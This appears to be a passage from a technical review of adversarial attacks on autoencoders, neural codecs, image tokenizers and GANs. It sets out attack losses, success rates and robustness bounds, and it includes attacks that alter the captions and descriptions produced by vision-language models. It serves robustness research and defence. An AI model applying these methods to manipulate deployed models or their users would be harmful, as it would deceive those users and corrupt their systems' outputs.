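The probability can jump even when the network's internal score, the logit, rises at a constant rate. Suppose an attack raises the target's logit steadily from −10 to +10. After 40% of the distance, the logit is −2 and the probability is 12%. After 60%, the logit is +2 and the probability is 88%. About three quarters of the total change in probability therefore takes place in a fifth of the distance.

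Carlini and Wagner (2016) independently found the same pattern in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They moved in a straight line from an original image to its adversarial version and tracked the target class's score before the final normalisation. Over the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

Part of the gap between classifiers and autoencoders therefore comes from how success is defined. An attack on a classifier succeeds once one score exceeds the rest, and any further change in the internal activations does not matter. The attack on an autoencoder had to bring hundreds or thousands of output pixels close to chosen values. Tabacof and colleagues mentioned an easier goal, ruining the reconstruction without making it resemble a chosen image, but did not pursue it.

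### An attack on shared compression

Kos and colleagues began with a practical reason to attack a generative model. In their scenario, two people share a VAE to save bandwidth. The sender encodes each picture and transmits only the latent code, which the receiver decodes. The attacker has a copy of the VAE but cannot tamper with the transmitted data, so they put an altered picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender likes the picture and sends it on, but the receiver's decoder produces something else, such as a request to pay money into the attacker's account. The same attack could work on stored data, for instance in a surveillance system that compresses video and analyses it later.

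They count an attack as successful if it finds a nearby input whose reconstruction belongs to a class the attacker chose, provided that the model normally reconstructs an image of a given class as an image of that class. Otherwise, every poor reconstruction by a badly trained model would count as a success. The class does not have to be in the training labels. For example, a forger might want the same digits in a different handwriting, and a few samples of that handwriting may be enough.

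Kos and colleagues trained VAEs and VAE-GANs but report mainly on the VAE-GANs, whose reconstructions were sharper. In a VAE-GAN, the decoder also serves as the GAN's generator, according to an ICML review of *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*. The team used codes of 50 numbers for MNIST, 1,024 for SVHN and 2,048 for CelebA, a set of celebrity faces scaled to 64 × 64 pixels. An SVHN image has 3,072 values, so its code was a third as long as the image, a much looser bottleneck than the 100 numbers Tabacof and colleagues allowed.

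All three of their attacks minimise

λ‖x′ − x‖ + 𝓛(x′)

by 1,000 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser, and they differ only in the loss 𝓛. In the formulas below, enc and dec are the encoder and decoder.

The classifier attack trains a small classifier c on the latent codes, leaving the encoder as it is, and then attacks encoder and classifier together as if they were one ordinary classifier. With t as the target label, the loss is

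𝓛 = cross-entropy( c(enc(x′)), t )

The output attack, which Kos and colleagues call the L_VAE attack, reuses the VAE's own training loss but compares the reconstruction with that of a target image x_t:

𝓛 = KL( q(z|x′) ‖ p(z) ) + cross-entropy( dec(enc(x_t)), dec(enc(x′)) )

The latent attack needs no decoder. It compares codes directly, as Tabacof and colleagues did, but by L2 distance:

𝓛 = ‖enc(x′) − z_t‖

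The target code z_t can be the code of one image or the average code of many. With an average, an attacker can aim for a style, such as thin, upright digits, without having any one image that shows it.

### Which attacks worked

Each attack changed the images by the following amounts on average. The times are for 1,000 adversarial examples.

| Attack | MNIST: L2 norm | MNIST: change per pixel | MNIST: seconds | SVHN: L2 norm | SVHN: change per pixel | SVHN: seconds |
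|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 0.120 | 277 | 1.77 | 0.032 | 274 |
| Output | 3.68 | 0.131 | 734 | 2.36 | 0.043 | 895 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 0.105 | 236 | 2.80 | 0.051 | 242 |

The change per pixel is a root mean square, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1. The output attack is slow because each step runs the decoder as well as the encoder. The classifier attack changed SVHN images least, but its small norm does not mean it was strong, since Kos and colleagues could not find a value of λ that made it effective on that dataset.

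To score thousands of attacks automatically, they re-encoded each reconstruction and passed the new code to the classifier c. They measured success as the share of reconstructions that c gave a label other than the original's and, more strictly, as the share that c gave the target label.

On MNIST, the classifier attack fooled c almost every time, but the reconstructions often didn't look like the target digit. When the target was 4, no reconstruction counted as a 4 under the stricter measure, whatever the original digit, and most looked like a 5. Kos and colleagues concluded that the classifier was easier to fool than the generative model. They suggested that c confidently labels codes unlike any it saw in training, and that the decoder cannot turn such codes into plausible digits. The latent attack avoids this problem because it targets a code known to decode properly. When the target was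 0, it succeeded under the stricter measure for every original digit in the test.

When the target was a single image of an 8, the latent attack scored 0% under the stricter measure for every original digit. Under the looser measure, it scored 100% for every original digit except 0, where it scored 0%. These scores would be expected if the attack reproduced its target faithfully and c misclassified that particular 8 as a 0. When the team instead used the average code of all 8s, the stricter score ranged from 12% to 100% across the original digits. The weakness of the automatic measure is that c depends on the encoder under attack, so an error in the encoder can affect the score as well as the reconstruction.

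Another problem with the looser measure is that, on SVHN, its value for the output attack depends mostly on the original digit and hardly at all on the target. About 12% of attacked 1s and 38% of attacked 8s received a wrong label, whichever digit the attacker aimed for. These figures probably reflect c's mistakes on ordinary reconstructions, but the team gives no baseline without an attack. The stricter measure never exceeded 13% for this attack.

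The team also judged 100 SVHN reconstructions by eye, with 0 as the target. About 85 from the latent attack were convincing zeros, compared with about 5 from the output attack. The automatic measure put the latent attack's success rate for the same target between 48% and 71%, so it seems to have understated the attack's success in this case.

The SVHN result does not show that output attacks are inherently weak. Both attacks used λ = 10, but their losses are on different scales, so the same λ may not penalize distortion equally. On CelebA, the order was reversed, and the output attack came closer to the target face with a smaller perturbation (an L2 norm of 8.98, against 9.78 for the latent attack). Kos and colleagues judged closeness by eye because faces have no natural classes. On MNIST, they found the two attacks about equally good, but one pair of tables contains identical percentages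 for both attacks in all 90 combinations of digits. Kos and colleagues call this expected because the target images were the same, but two different loss functions are unlikely to agree to a hundredth of a percent, so one table may be a copy of the other.

The output attack worked on two of the three datasets here, so the blurring that Tabacof and colleagues saw may have come from their models or settings. Kos and colleagues noted the conflict but could not resolve it, because Tabacof and colleagues gave no details of their failed attack.

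Kos and colleagues tried an untargeted, single-step attack on 100 digits, using the fast gradient sign method with the VAE loss. None of the digits changed class in the VAE's reconstructions, and only two did in the VAE-GAN's. The same method had raised the error of MNIST classifiers to about 90% or more. As a control, the team added random noise to the digits, and the reconstructions barely changed. However, the noise matched the size of the perturbations from the single-step attack, not those from the more successful latent attack.

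### How visible the changes were

On the 0 to 255 scale used in image files, the latent attack's average change per pixel was about 27 on MNIST, 13 on SVHN and 22 on CelebA. Many of these perturbations are plainly visible. Sabour and colleagues had usually allowed no pixel to change by more than 10.

MNIST digits usually stay readable after changes of this size, so the altered inputs still count as adversarial examples. This is less clear for SVHN. Kos and colleagues show twelve attacks aimed at a zero, eleven of which produced one. But two of the twelve altered inputs looked like zeros themselves, and two more could pass for either the original digit or a zero, depending on whether the viewer focused on the light or the dark areas. In up to a third of these cases, the attacker had partly drawn a zero into the input, so the decoder was not clearly wrong to produce one.

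Classifiers can be fooled with much smaller changes. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label, needed an average L2 norm of 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10, whose images are the same size as SVHN's. The latent attack's norms, 2.96 on MNIST and 2.80 on SVHN, are 1.7 and 8.5 times as large. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Carlini and Wagner searched for the best trade-off for each image, whereas Kos and colleagues fixed λ in advance. CIFAR-10 and SVHN are also different datasets, and making a model output a whole target image is harder than making it output a chosen label.

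However, the perturbations are small compared with what it would take to replace the picture. Two random MNIST digits lie roughly 10 apart in L2 norm, and the latent attack turned one digit's reconstruction into another's with a perturbation less than a third that size. This is consistent with the curves of Tabacof and colleagues, which levelled off well before a distortion of 1. The two teams differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Both found that an attacker can steer an autoencoder towards a chosen picture with much less change to the input than would be needed if the autoencoder copied its input perfectly, but that this takes more change than fooling a classifier. Kos and colleagues emphasised the first finding, and Tabacof and colleagues the second.

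### The compression scenario on later codecs

Neural image compression was still experimental in 2017, and Kos and colleagues did not attack an actual compression system. Madden, Dorje and Li did so in *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations* (2025). A neural codec passes an image through an encoder network, rounds the output and packs it into a string of bits. Madden's team tried to find two visibly different images that produce exactly the same bits. This is a stricter goal than in Kos and colleagues' scenario, where the receiver only has to see roughly the picture the attacker intended.

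They minimised ‖enc(x′) − enc(x_t)‖, the same loss as in the latent attack, and ignored the rounding. An unrestricted search tended to turn the input into the target image, so they let it change only every third row of pixels, which left most of the source image unchanged. They set no limit on the size of the changes and stopped as soon as the bits matched.

For two codecs from the same family with different activation functions, every attempt to produce a collision succeeded at the three lowest quality settings. At the fourth setting, the success rate was 32% on faces and over 90% on two sets of photographs, and at higher settings it was zero. For a third codec, which has a more elaborate model of its latent code, at most 33% of attempts succeeded, and none did at the third setting or above. No attempt succeeded against JPEG, whose transform, unlike a neural encoder, is guaranteed to preserve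 distances. Two images can therefore share the same JPEG bits only if they differ in the small components that JPEG discards.

These images were visibly noisy. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they averaged 0.71 to 0.75 against their sources and 0.11 to 0.18 against the targets. Ordinary PGD produced no collisions when Madden and colleagues limited changes to a tenth of the pixel range. With a looser limit it succeeded 5% of the time, but the images then bore almost no resemblance to their sources.

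They also tested transfer, which neither team had done in 2016 and 2017. Between 90% and 97% of the collisions found on one of the two related codecs also occurred on the other, but none transferred to or from the third. The zero is weak evidence against transfer, because a collision requires every bit to match, and a perturbation could fall short of that and still move the picture most of the way towards the target. The high figure also needs caution, because the two related codecs may be more alike than two separately trained networks usually are. Their success rates were identical on every dataset and setting, even where those rates were 32%, 92% and 94%.

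Running parts of the codec at lower numerical precision reduced the success rate to zero. This would protect a digital signature computed from the compressed bits, but it may do little to protect the receiver in the scenario of Kos and colleagues. In early trials with reduced precision, the attack still brought the latent codes as close together as before, but the bits no longer matched exactly. Nearly identical codes would normally decode to nearly identical pictures.

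### What the experiments of 2017 support

Kos and colleagues concluded that their results support the hypothesis "that adversarial examples are a general phenomenon for current neural network architectures". They published the paper at a 2018 security workshop of the engineering society IEEE.

The study gives good evidence that an attacker who has full access to the model and can run many steps can find adversarial examples. The latent attack used a standard optimiser, took about a quarter of a second per image and worked on most of the images tried. The attacker needs many steps because a single gradient step achieved almost nothing.

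The study also supports the existence of adversarial examples for generative models, though with larger perturbations than classifiers require. On MNIST, most test digits had a nearby image that the VAE-GAN reconstructed as a different digit. The SVHN result is weaker because some of the altered inputs were ambiguous, and the CelebA result is based on visual comparison. The study provides no evidence for or against adversarial examples at the small perturbation sizes common in tests of classifiers, such as an L2 norm of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Later work measured the resistance of autoencoders more systematically and with stronger attacks.

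The study contains no evidence about transfer, since the team tested every perturbation on the same model they used to compute it. It also does not test for a common cause. Tabacof and colleagues found straight lines in both autoencoders and classifiers, which hint at a shared mechanism and which they saw as support for the linearity argument. But the failure of the linearised attack on CaffeNet suggests otherwise, and no experiment from this period compared the two explanations on a single model.

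The experiments also cover less variety than the word "architectures" suggests. A VAE-GAN's encoder is a convolutional network that turns an image into a vector, like most image classifiers of the time without their last layer. Sabour and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can manipulate such vectors. The new finding was that a decoder turns the manipulated vector into a convincing picture.

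### Attacking the encoder and attacking generation

A VAE can generate new images without its encoder by drawing a code from the prior p(z) and decoding it. All the attacks described so far change an image before it enters the encoder, so they test reconstruction and provide little direct evidence about generation. In the latent attack, the decoder receives a code close to that of a real target image and correctly produces the matching picture. The output attack uses the decoder's gradients but still changes only the encoder's input.

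The error can be located more precisely. For any image x, a VAE's decoder and prior together imply a posterior p(z|x), the distribution of codes that could have produced x. The encoder's q(z|x) is a fast approximation to it, and

log p(x) = evidence lower bound + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

so the last term measures how far the encoder is from the right answer. Training reduces this error on average over the training images, which leaves room for nearby images on which it is large.

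Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, tested whether attacks exploit this gap. They suspected that an attacked image receives a code to which the model's own posterior gives low probability. If so, the decoder already contains the information needed to correct the error. They started from the attacked code and ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses gradients to move towards more probable codes. The quantity that guides it is

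log p(x′|z) + log p(z)

which is high when z is plausible under the prior and decodes to something like x′. Since x′ still looks like the original image, the search should lead back towards a code for the original. The team did not retrain or change the encoder, the decoder or the prior.

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.2 per pixel, the attack reduced the similarity between the reconstructions of the original and altered images to 0.36, where 1 means identical. The correction raised the similarity to 0.76, and on a version of MNIST with coloured digits it raised it from 0.19 to 0.90. The decoder could therefore still produce something close to the right digit, and much of the damage came from the code the encoder gave it. These figures are for an attacker who does not know about the correction.

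On Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the similarity rose only from 0.47 to 0.54. The sampler may not have run long enough to reach a good code. Or the posterior may have shifted, so that the decoder and prior favoured a wrong code for the altered image. The weakness would then be in the generative model as well as the encoder. Kuzina and colleagues prove that the posterior changes little, but only in the limit of vanishingly small perturbations, and a perturbation of 0.2 is a fifth of the pixel range.

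## How much autoencoders resist: tests from 2018 to 2026

In 2016, Tabacof and colleagues called autoencoders much more robust than classifiers, based on the attacks they had tried. Many classifier defences had also looked strong until someone wrote a better attack. Later researchers therefore ran different attacks on the same autoencoders, derived limits on how far a small perturbation can move a reconstruction, and looked for reasons why an attack might stall.

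### A score for resistance

Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), two of whom were on the 2016 team, ran a larger experiment in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* and replaced the visual comparison of curves with a single number. For each pair of original and target images, they ran an attack with 51 different penalties on distortion, from zero to 2²⁰. Each run gives one point on a graph. The horizontal axis shows how much the input changed, scaled as in 2016 so that 1 is the distance from the original to the target. The vertical axis shows how far the reconstruction still is from the target. It runs from 1, where the reconstruction starts, to 0, which is as close as the model comes when it reconstructs the target itself.

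A model's score is the area under its distortion-distortion curve, multiplied by 100, and a higher score means more resistance. A model that copied its input perfectly would score 50 under the best possible attack, because its curve would be a straight line. A score far above 50 therefore means either that the reconstruction hardly changes until the input is almost the target, or that the attack has missed perturbations as simple as a blend of the original and the target.

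The team tested a VAE with fully connected layers, a VAE with convolutional layers, and DRAW with and without its attention mechanism. DRAW is a recurrent VAE that builds an image in steps, and attention restricts each step to a small window of the image. They varied the number of steps, the size of the latent code, the dataset and the layer under attack, which made 72 combinations, and tested each on 20 image pairs. The table shows the average scores for five of the six models and settings.

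| Model | MNIST, latent attack | MNIST, output attack | SVHN, latent attack | SVHN, output attack | CelebA, latent attack | CelebA, output attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 27 | 35 | 19 | 19 | 31 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 35 | 56 | 18 | 19 | 28 | 24 |
| DRAW with attention, 1 step | 35 | 48 | 27 | 27 | 36 | 35 |
| DRAW without attention, 16 steps | 71 | 29 | 74 | 21 | 81 | 29 |
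| DRAW with attention, 16 steps | 91 | 69 | 96 | 34 | 97 | 40 |

### Why DRAW looked almost invulnerable

On SVHN, DRAW with attention and 16 steps scored 96 under the latent attack and 34 under the output attack. The latent attack alone would have suggested that small perturbations barely affect the model. Both attacks search the same set of images, so the latent attack could have used any perturbation that the output attack found. With no penalty on distortion, simply turning the input into the target would solve the latent attack's objective, but the score of 96 suggests that the attack seldom came close to this. One possible reason is that its gradient has to pass through 16 recurrent steps.

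Without attention, increasing DRAW's steps from 1 to 16 raised its average score against latent attacks from 19 to 75, but its score against output attacks stayed at about 26. The extra steps therefore seem to have hindered the latent attack's search without making the model harder to fool, as happens with gradient masking. Attention is more likely to have provided real protection, because it raised the scores against both attacks.

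Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that recurrence and attention both contribute to DRAW's resistance, based partly on scores averaged over the two attacks. The 16-step model with attention averaged 65 on SVHN. An attacker would use whichever attack works better, so the lower of the two scores matters more than the average, and a third attack might produce an even lower one. On the convolutional VAE for MNIST, the latent attack was stronger, so neither attack can replace the other in testing.

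The new results also cast doubt on the 2016 finding that output attacks only blur the picture. On the fully connected VAE, output attacks averaged 27 and latent attacks 25. But the team still concluded that no attack reproduced its target well without immediately visible changes to the input.

### How encoder noise protects a VAE

A VAE's encoder outputs a distribution, so the same image gives a slightly different reconstruction each time. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, therefore defined robustness with a tolerance r. A VAE is robust to a perturbation if the reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within distance r of the one that the unaltered image gives when the encoder adds no noise. They derived a radius inside which every perturbation meets this condition:

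radius ≥ σ_min · Φ⁻¹(P) / ‖J‖

Here σ_min is the smallest standard deviation the encoder assigns to any coordinate of the code. J is the matrix of derivatives of the encoder's mean, and its norm measures how fast the code moves as the image changes. P is the probability that the unaltered image's reconstruction stays within r. The function Φ⁻¹ converts P into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and 1.96 for 97.5%.

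Noise helps because the decoder trains on noisy codes and learns to turn codes near an image's mean code into roughly the same picture. An attacker therefore has to move the code by more than the usual noise to change the picture. The decoder affects the formula only through P, since a smoother decoder keeps more of the noisy reconstructions within r.

Suppose σ_min is 0.1, the norm of J is 0.5 and P is 97.5%. The safe radius is then at least 0.39. Doubling the noise would double this guaranteed radius if P stayed the same. But if the extra noise lowers P to 84%, the guaranteed radius is only 0.40, and if P falls to 50%, there is no guaranteed radius.

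Camuto's team confirmed on MNIST that adding a constant to the encoder's standard deviation widened the measured margin. *Variational Autoencoders* (2021) reports a related effect in fully connected VAEs, where more encoder noise also makes the decoder smoother.

The β-VAE is a common way to get a noisier encoder. It multiplies the Kullback-Leibler term in the training objective by a number β greater than 1. Camuto and colleagues found that a larger β gave more resistance, up to the point where it ruined the reconstructions. Kuzina and colleagues had mixed results, even though they chose the most robust of three values of β. When each pixel could change by up to 0.2, the β-VAE raised the similarity between the reconstructions of the original and altered images from 0.36 to 0.50 on MNIST but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.41 on Fashion MNIST. This does not contradict the formula, which relies on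 a linear approximation of the encoder that holds for small perturbations, while changing all 784 pixels by 0.2 gives an L2 norm of 5.6.

### A guarantee before training

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, removed the approximation by limiting the networks themselves. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the decoder's constant is a, the encoder's is b and the encoder's noise σ is fixed, then

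radius ≥ √( (1 − ε)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖² ) / b

where ε is the required probability that the reconstruction stays within r. Every quantity in the formula is chosen before training. To enforce the constants, the team adjusted the weights so that no layer could stretch distances, used an activation function that only sorts its inputs, and then multiplied each layer's output by a fixed factor.

In their experiments, r was 8 and ε was one half. With a noise norm of 0.1 and both constants set to 5, the formula gives a radius of 0.22. The latent attack of Kos and colleagues used perturbations about 13 times that size on MNIST. An r of 8 is also a generous tolerance, because two random MNIST digits are only about 10 apart. The guarantee therefore covers small perturbations and rules out only very large changes to the picture.

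Attacks on these VAEs needed larger perturbations than the proven minimum, so the bound is loose. On average, the constrained VAEs resisted attacks better than a standard one. Only constants between about 5 and 10 were useful, because lower values degraded the reconstructions too much and higher values made the models no more robust than ordinary VAEs. All the networks were small, with three fully connected layers and usually a code of ten numbers. These VAEs are not yet a counterexample to the claim that accurate autoencoders have adversarial examples.

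### Correcting the code afterwards

Kuzina's team used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to correct the VAE's latent codes without changing the VAE itself. Each step combines a random push with a move towards more probable codes. The team tried up to 1,000 steps per image, which makes encoding much slower.

The correction helped reconstructions much more than it helped a classifier that uses the codes. On MNIST, it raised the classifier's accuracy from 5% to only 19% under attacks with a budget of 0.2. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered digits from 90% to 76%.

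Kuzina and colleagues also attacked the VAE and the correction together, and found this much harder than attacking the VAE alone. This is weak evidence that the combination is robust, because a long chain of random steps can mask gradients. The team used only projected gradient descent and recommended that others try more sophisticated adaptive attacks.

### How an autoencoder can hide its own weakness

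Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, proposed a general reason why attacks on autoencoders stall. A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors, called singular values, in different directions. When an attacker computes the gradient backwards from the output, each layer scales it by the same factors. If some are close to zero, part of the gradient almost disappears before it reaches the image. Autoencoders are prone to this because they compress their input.

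Their attack, GRILL, adds gradients that start closer to the image:

1. Run the original and the altered image through the network and record the output of every layer.
2. For each intermediate layer k, measure the distance δ_k between the two results.
3. Measure the distance δ* between the two final outputs.
4. Change the altered image to increase δ* · Σδ_k, and clip it back to the budget.

By the product rule, the gradient of this loss is

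(Σδ_k) · ∇δ* + δ* · Σ∇δ_k

The first term may fade on its way back from the output. The second contains gradients from early layers, which pass through fewer matrices.

For example, an attack might change the two inputs of a two-layer network by d₁ and d₂, starting from d₁ = d₂ = 0.01. The first layer doubles both values. The second layer leaves the first value unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.001, so one of its singular values is tiny. Distances here are sums of squares.

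| Quantity | Value | Gradient for d₁ | Gradient for d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output distance δ* | 0.0004 | 0.08 | 0.00000008 |
| Layer distance δ₁ | 0.0008 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Product δ* · δ₁ | 0.00000032 | 0.000096 | 0.000032 |

An attack on the output alone pushes d₁ a million times harder than d₂, so d₂ hardly moves. With the product, the attack pushes d₂ a third as hard as d₁.

If the network is exactly as described, the extra push on d₂ has almost no effect on the output. It helps only when the network is nonlinear. Suppose the first layer also contains a unit that stays off until d₂ exceeds 0.05, and then adds 20 times the excess to the first value. With a budget of 0.1 per input, the output attack raises d₁ to 0.1 and changes the output by 0.2. GRILL also raises d₂ to 0.1, which switches the unit on, and the output changes by 1.2. The output attack misses this larger change because the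 tiny singular value makes the gradient with respect to d₂ almost zero at the starting point.

Ramanaik's team also tried the sum of the layer distances without the factor δ*, which produced weaker attacks. If the output gradient had vanished completely, the losses with and without δ* would have pushed the image in the same direction, so the gradient in these models was probably weak but still useful.

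### What GRILL gained

In the main tests, the attacks searched for a single perturbation that distorts the reconstructions of many images at once. The table shows how much more distortion GRILL caused than the strongest competing attack. In the last column, both attacks accounted for the Monte Carlo correction.

| Autoencoder | Conditioning of its layers | Gain without a defence | Largest gain against the correction |
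|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE, a deep VAE with many levels of latent codes | Near-zero singular values in many layers | 38% to 57% | 102% |
| DiffAE, which decodes with a diffusion model | Severe in the last encoder layer | 14% to 16% | 15% |
| TC-VAE, a relative of the β-VAE | Mild | Up to 13% | 35% |
| β-VAE | Mild | About zero | 78% |
| MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images | Mild | About zero | None |

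Without a defence, the largest gain came on the model with the most near-zero singular values, as the explanation predicts. The gains against the correction fit the explanation less well, because the gain on β-VAE was 78% even though it had only mild conditioning problems. Ramanaik and colleagues attribute this to the correction suppressing the gradients that ordinary latent attacks use. The correction still reduced the total damage, so it offers some protection, but less than tests with attacks that stall against it would suggest.

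Decoding is slow in NVAE and DiffAE, so the team compared GRILL only with latent attacks on these models. On DRAW, the output attack was the one that revealed the weakness, and it might have narrowed the gap on NVAE and DiffAE too. The attack budgets also ranged from 0.025 to 0.05 for NVAE, close to those common for classifiers, but from 0.21 to 0.30 for DiffAE. Even if DiffAE's pixel values run from −1 to 1, which would halve its budget on the usual scale, the budget would still be more than three times 8/255.

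The team also tried GRILL on two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, which answer questions about images. They treated the scores for the next word as the output and the hidden states as intermediate layers. Both models have many near-zero singular values. On 300 images, GRILL changed the meaning of Gemma 3's descriptions more than each of five existing attacks did. The team shows only examples for Qwen 2.5.

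The perturbation budgets for Gemma 3 were at most 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adjacent pixel values in the usual image format are about 0.004 apart on that scale, so saving the altered picture would round the whole perturbation away. With larger budgets, the other attacks caused comparable damage. For these models, the result mainly concerns how efficiently an attacker can search when the budget is extremely small.

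### Autoencoders with discrete codes

GRILL does not directly apply to autoencoders with discrete codes, such as image tokenizers. A tokenizer's encoder produces a sequence of vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, which lets a language model process an image as a series of tokens. Small changes to a vector usually leave its token unchanged, so one might expect this rounding to protect against attacks.

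Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, attacked the vectors before rounding, pushing them as far as possible from their original positions. The attack needs neither labels nor a target. With a budget of 4/255, it visibly distorted the reconstructions of some tokenizers, TiTok's most of all. FlexTok's reconstructions stayed clearly recognisable, but the attack fooled classifiers built on the two tokenizers about equally well. The team also used a targeted version, which tries to match an image's tokens to those of a chosen picture, to make a language model output a caption of the attacker's choice.

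Training can remove much of this weakness. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, attacks with a budget of 2/255 reduced the accuracy of a classifier based on the tokenizer UniTok from 99.2% to zero. Bhagwatkar and colleagues then retrained the encoder to give altered images the same vectors as the originals. This raised the classifier's accuracy under attack to 92.1% without lowering its accuracy on unaltered images.

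Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, tested classifiers that read either the reconstructed image or the codes directly. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most one step on the scale used in image files. Performance was measured by AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of cases and 0.5 for chance. On a medical tokenizer called MedITok, an attack that used no labels reduced the AUC of the code classifier from 0.919 to 0.239, while the reconstruction classifier still scored 0.923. An attack that used the diagnosis and the reconstruction classifier's gradients reduced that classifier's AUC to 0.000, while the code classifier scored 0.744.

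That zero is weak evidence about the autoencoder, because the image classifiers also fell to zero when the team attacked them without a tokenizer. The reconstruction may have passed on a perturbation that the classifier could not handle. The results for the codes are more informative. A control attack changed 99.3% of MedITok's tokens but stopped pushing each vector once its token had changed, and the AUC fell only to 0.868. The damage therefore came from how far the vectors moved, as it does in a continuous latent code.

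### What the later tests change about the two early studies

The DRAW results show that a latent attack can fail on a model that an output attack can steer, and GRILL shows that ordinary attacks make some deep autoencoders look more robust than they are. But vanishing gradients probably don't explain the 2016 verdict, because Tabacof and colleagues attacked small VAEs, and GRILL gained almost nothing on the mildly conditioned β-VAE. Nobody in these studies checked this by running the new attacks on the 2016 models.

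The attacker's goal probably accounts for more of the difference. The early teams wanted the autoencoder to produce a particular picture, while GRILL and the untargeted attack on tokenizers are only meant to change the output as much as possible. Other goals are easier still. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), a survey of neural compression, describes attacks that increase the number of bits an image takes up instead of damaging the picture. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer attacked detectors that label an image as fake if an autoencoder reconstructs it well. An attacker only has to raise the reconstruction error past a threshold, and imperceptible changes were enough. These perturbations also transferred between detectors, which all rely on reconstruction error.

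Autoencoders have adversarial examples at the small perturbation budgets used for classifiers, at least when the attacker does not need a specific picture. For most of the models here, it is still unknown whether an attacker can obtain a chosen picture with an invisible change, because GRILL has no target and the targeted attack on tokenizers aimed at a caption rather than a picture.

The theory also leaves much of the variation between models unexplained. Near-zero singular values can explain why an attack fails to find a weakness, but not why the weakness exists. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues expected SVHN to be harder to attack than MNIST, but found the reverse and had no firm explanation. Bhagwatkar's team suspect that structural differences between the tokenizers explain why FlexTok's reconstructions withstand attacks better than TiTok's, but have not identified which differences matter.

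## GANs and normalizing flows: attacks on latent codes and likelihoods

The attacks on VAEs altered an input image, so a person could judge what the model should have produced. A plain GAN's generator takes only a latent code, often 100 to 512 random numbers, so there is no input image to judge its output against. Researchers have therefore attacked the latent code, GANs that take a photograph as input, and the discriminator. Attacks on normalizing flows can also target the likelihood the model assigns to each image.

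### Latent codes that produce foreign images

Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, tried to make trained generators draw pictures unlike anything in their training data. Their attacker wants to put offensive images on a website that runs a GAN on codes submitted by users. The site checks that each code looks like ordinary random noise before it draws the picture. For a target picture x_t, the attacker uses gradient descent to find the code z that solves

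minimise d(x_t, G(z)) + Σ ωᵢ (mᵢ(z) − μᵢ)²

where d measures the difference between two images, mᵢ(z) is the average of the i-th powers of the numbers in z, and μᵢ is the value that genuine noise would give on average. The weights ωᵢ set how closely the two must agree. The sum covers the first four powers for Gaussian codes and the first six for uniform ones.

Pasquini and colleagues trained DCGANs, an early convolutional design, on CIFAR-10, SVHN and a version of MNIST with coloured backgrounds. They tried to reproduce 128 pictures from other datasets, including faces, shoes and handwritten characters. With Gaussian codes of 512 numbers, the root-mean-square error per pixel was about 6% of the pixel range for the CIFAR-10 generator and 10% for the SVHN generator. With only 100 numbers, the errors were 10% and 14%. The MNIST generator failed to reproduce the pictures, with errors of 21% or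 more. They found that the attack worked better on generators trained on more varied images.

Between 99% and 100% of the hostile codes passed the Anderson-Darling test, which checks whether a set of numbers could have come from a given distribution. At the 5% significance level, about one genuine code in twenty should fail, so the hostile codes were slightly too regular, and a site that examined many codes from one user might notice. The test also ignores the order of the numbers, so shuffling a hostile code would leave its result unchanged but would generally change the picture. Passing the test therefore does not mean that the generator is likely to produce a foreign image by chance.

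The attack also worked on ACGANs, which take a class label as well as a latent code, even when the site chose the label. It made a larger GAN trained on celebrity faces produce a handwritten digit. But Pasquini and colleagues had difficulty attacking a group of GANs built from residual networks, even when these were trained on CIFAR-10. They suspected that the architecture was responsible.

These results show that a generator's range is much wider than its training data. They do not show that a small change to a normal input causes a failure, because the search could move any distance from its random starting code. A closer test of adversarial examples would start from a code that produces a normal face and look for a change, much smaller than the usual distance between two random codes, that makes the output something other than a face. The team came closest to this by generating images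 from codes on the straight line between an ordinary code and an adversarial one. The face deformed unevenly into a digit along the way, but the team did not measure how small a step was enough to spoil it.

The range of images a generator can produce also matters for Defense-GAN, a 2018 method that uses a generator to protect a classifier. As Pasquini and colleagues describe it, the method searches for the latent code that generates the image closest to the input, then gives the classifier the generated image. This is meant to remove adversarial perturbations, which a generator trained on clean images should be unable to reproduce. A generator that can generate images of shoes after training on CIFAR-10 may also be able to reproduce some perturbations, although this experiment did not test that.

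### Large changes that leave the output alone

An ordinary adversarial example exploits a model that is too sensitive to small changes in its input. In *Adversarial Attack Type I*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018) studied the opposite fault in classifiers, where an input changes enough to alter its correct label but the classifier's answer stays the same. They called this a Type I attack and the usual kind a Type II attack.

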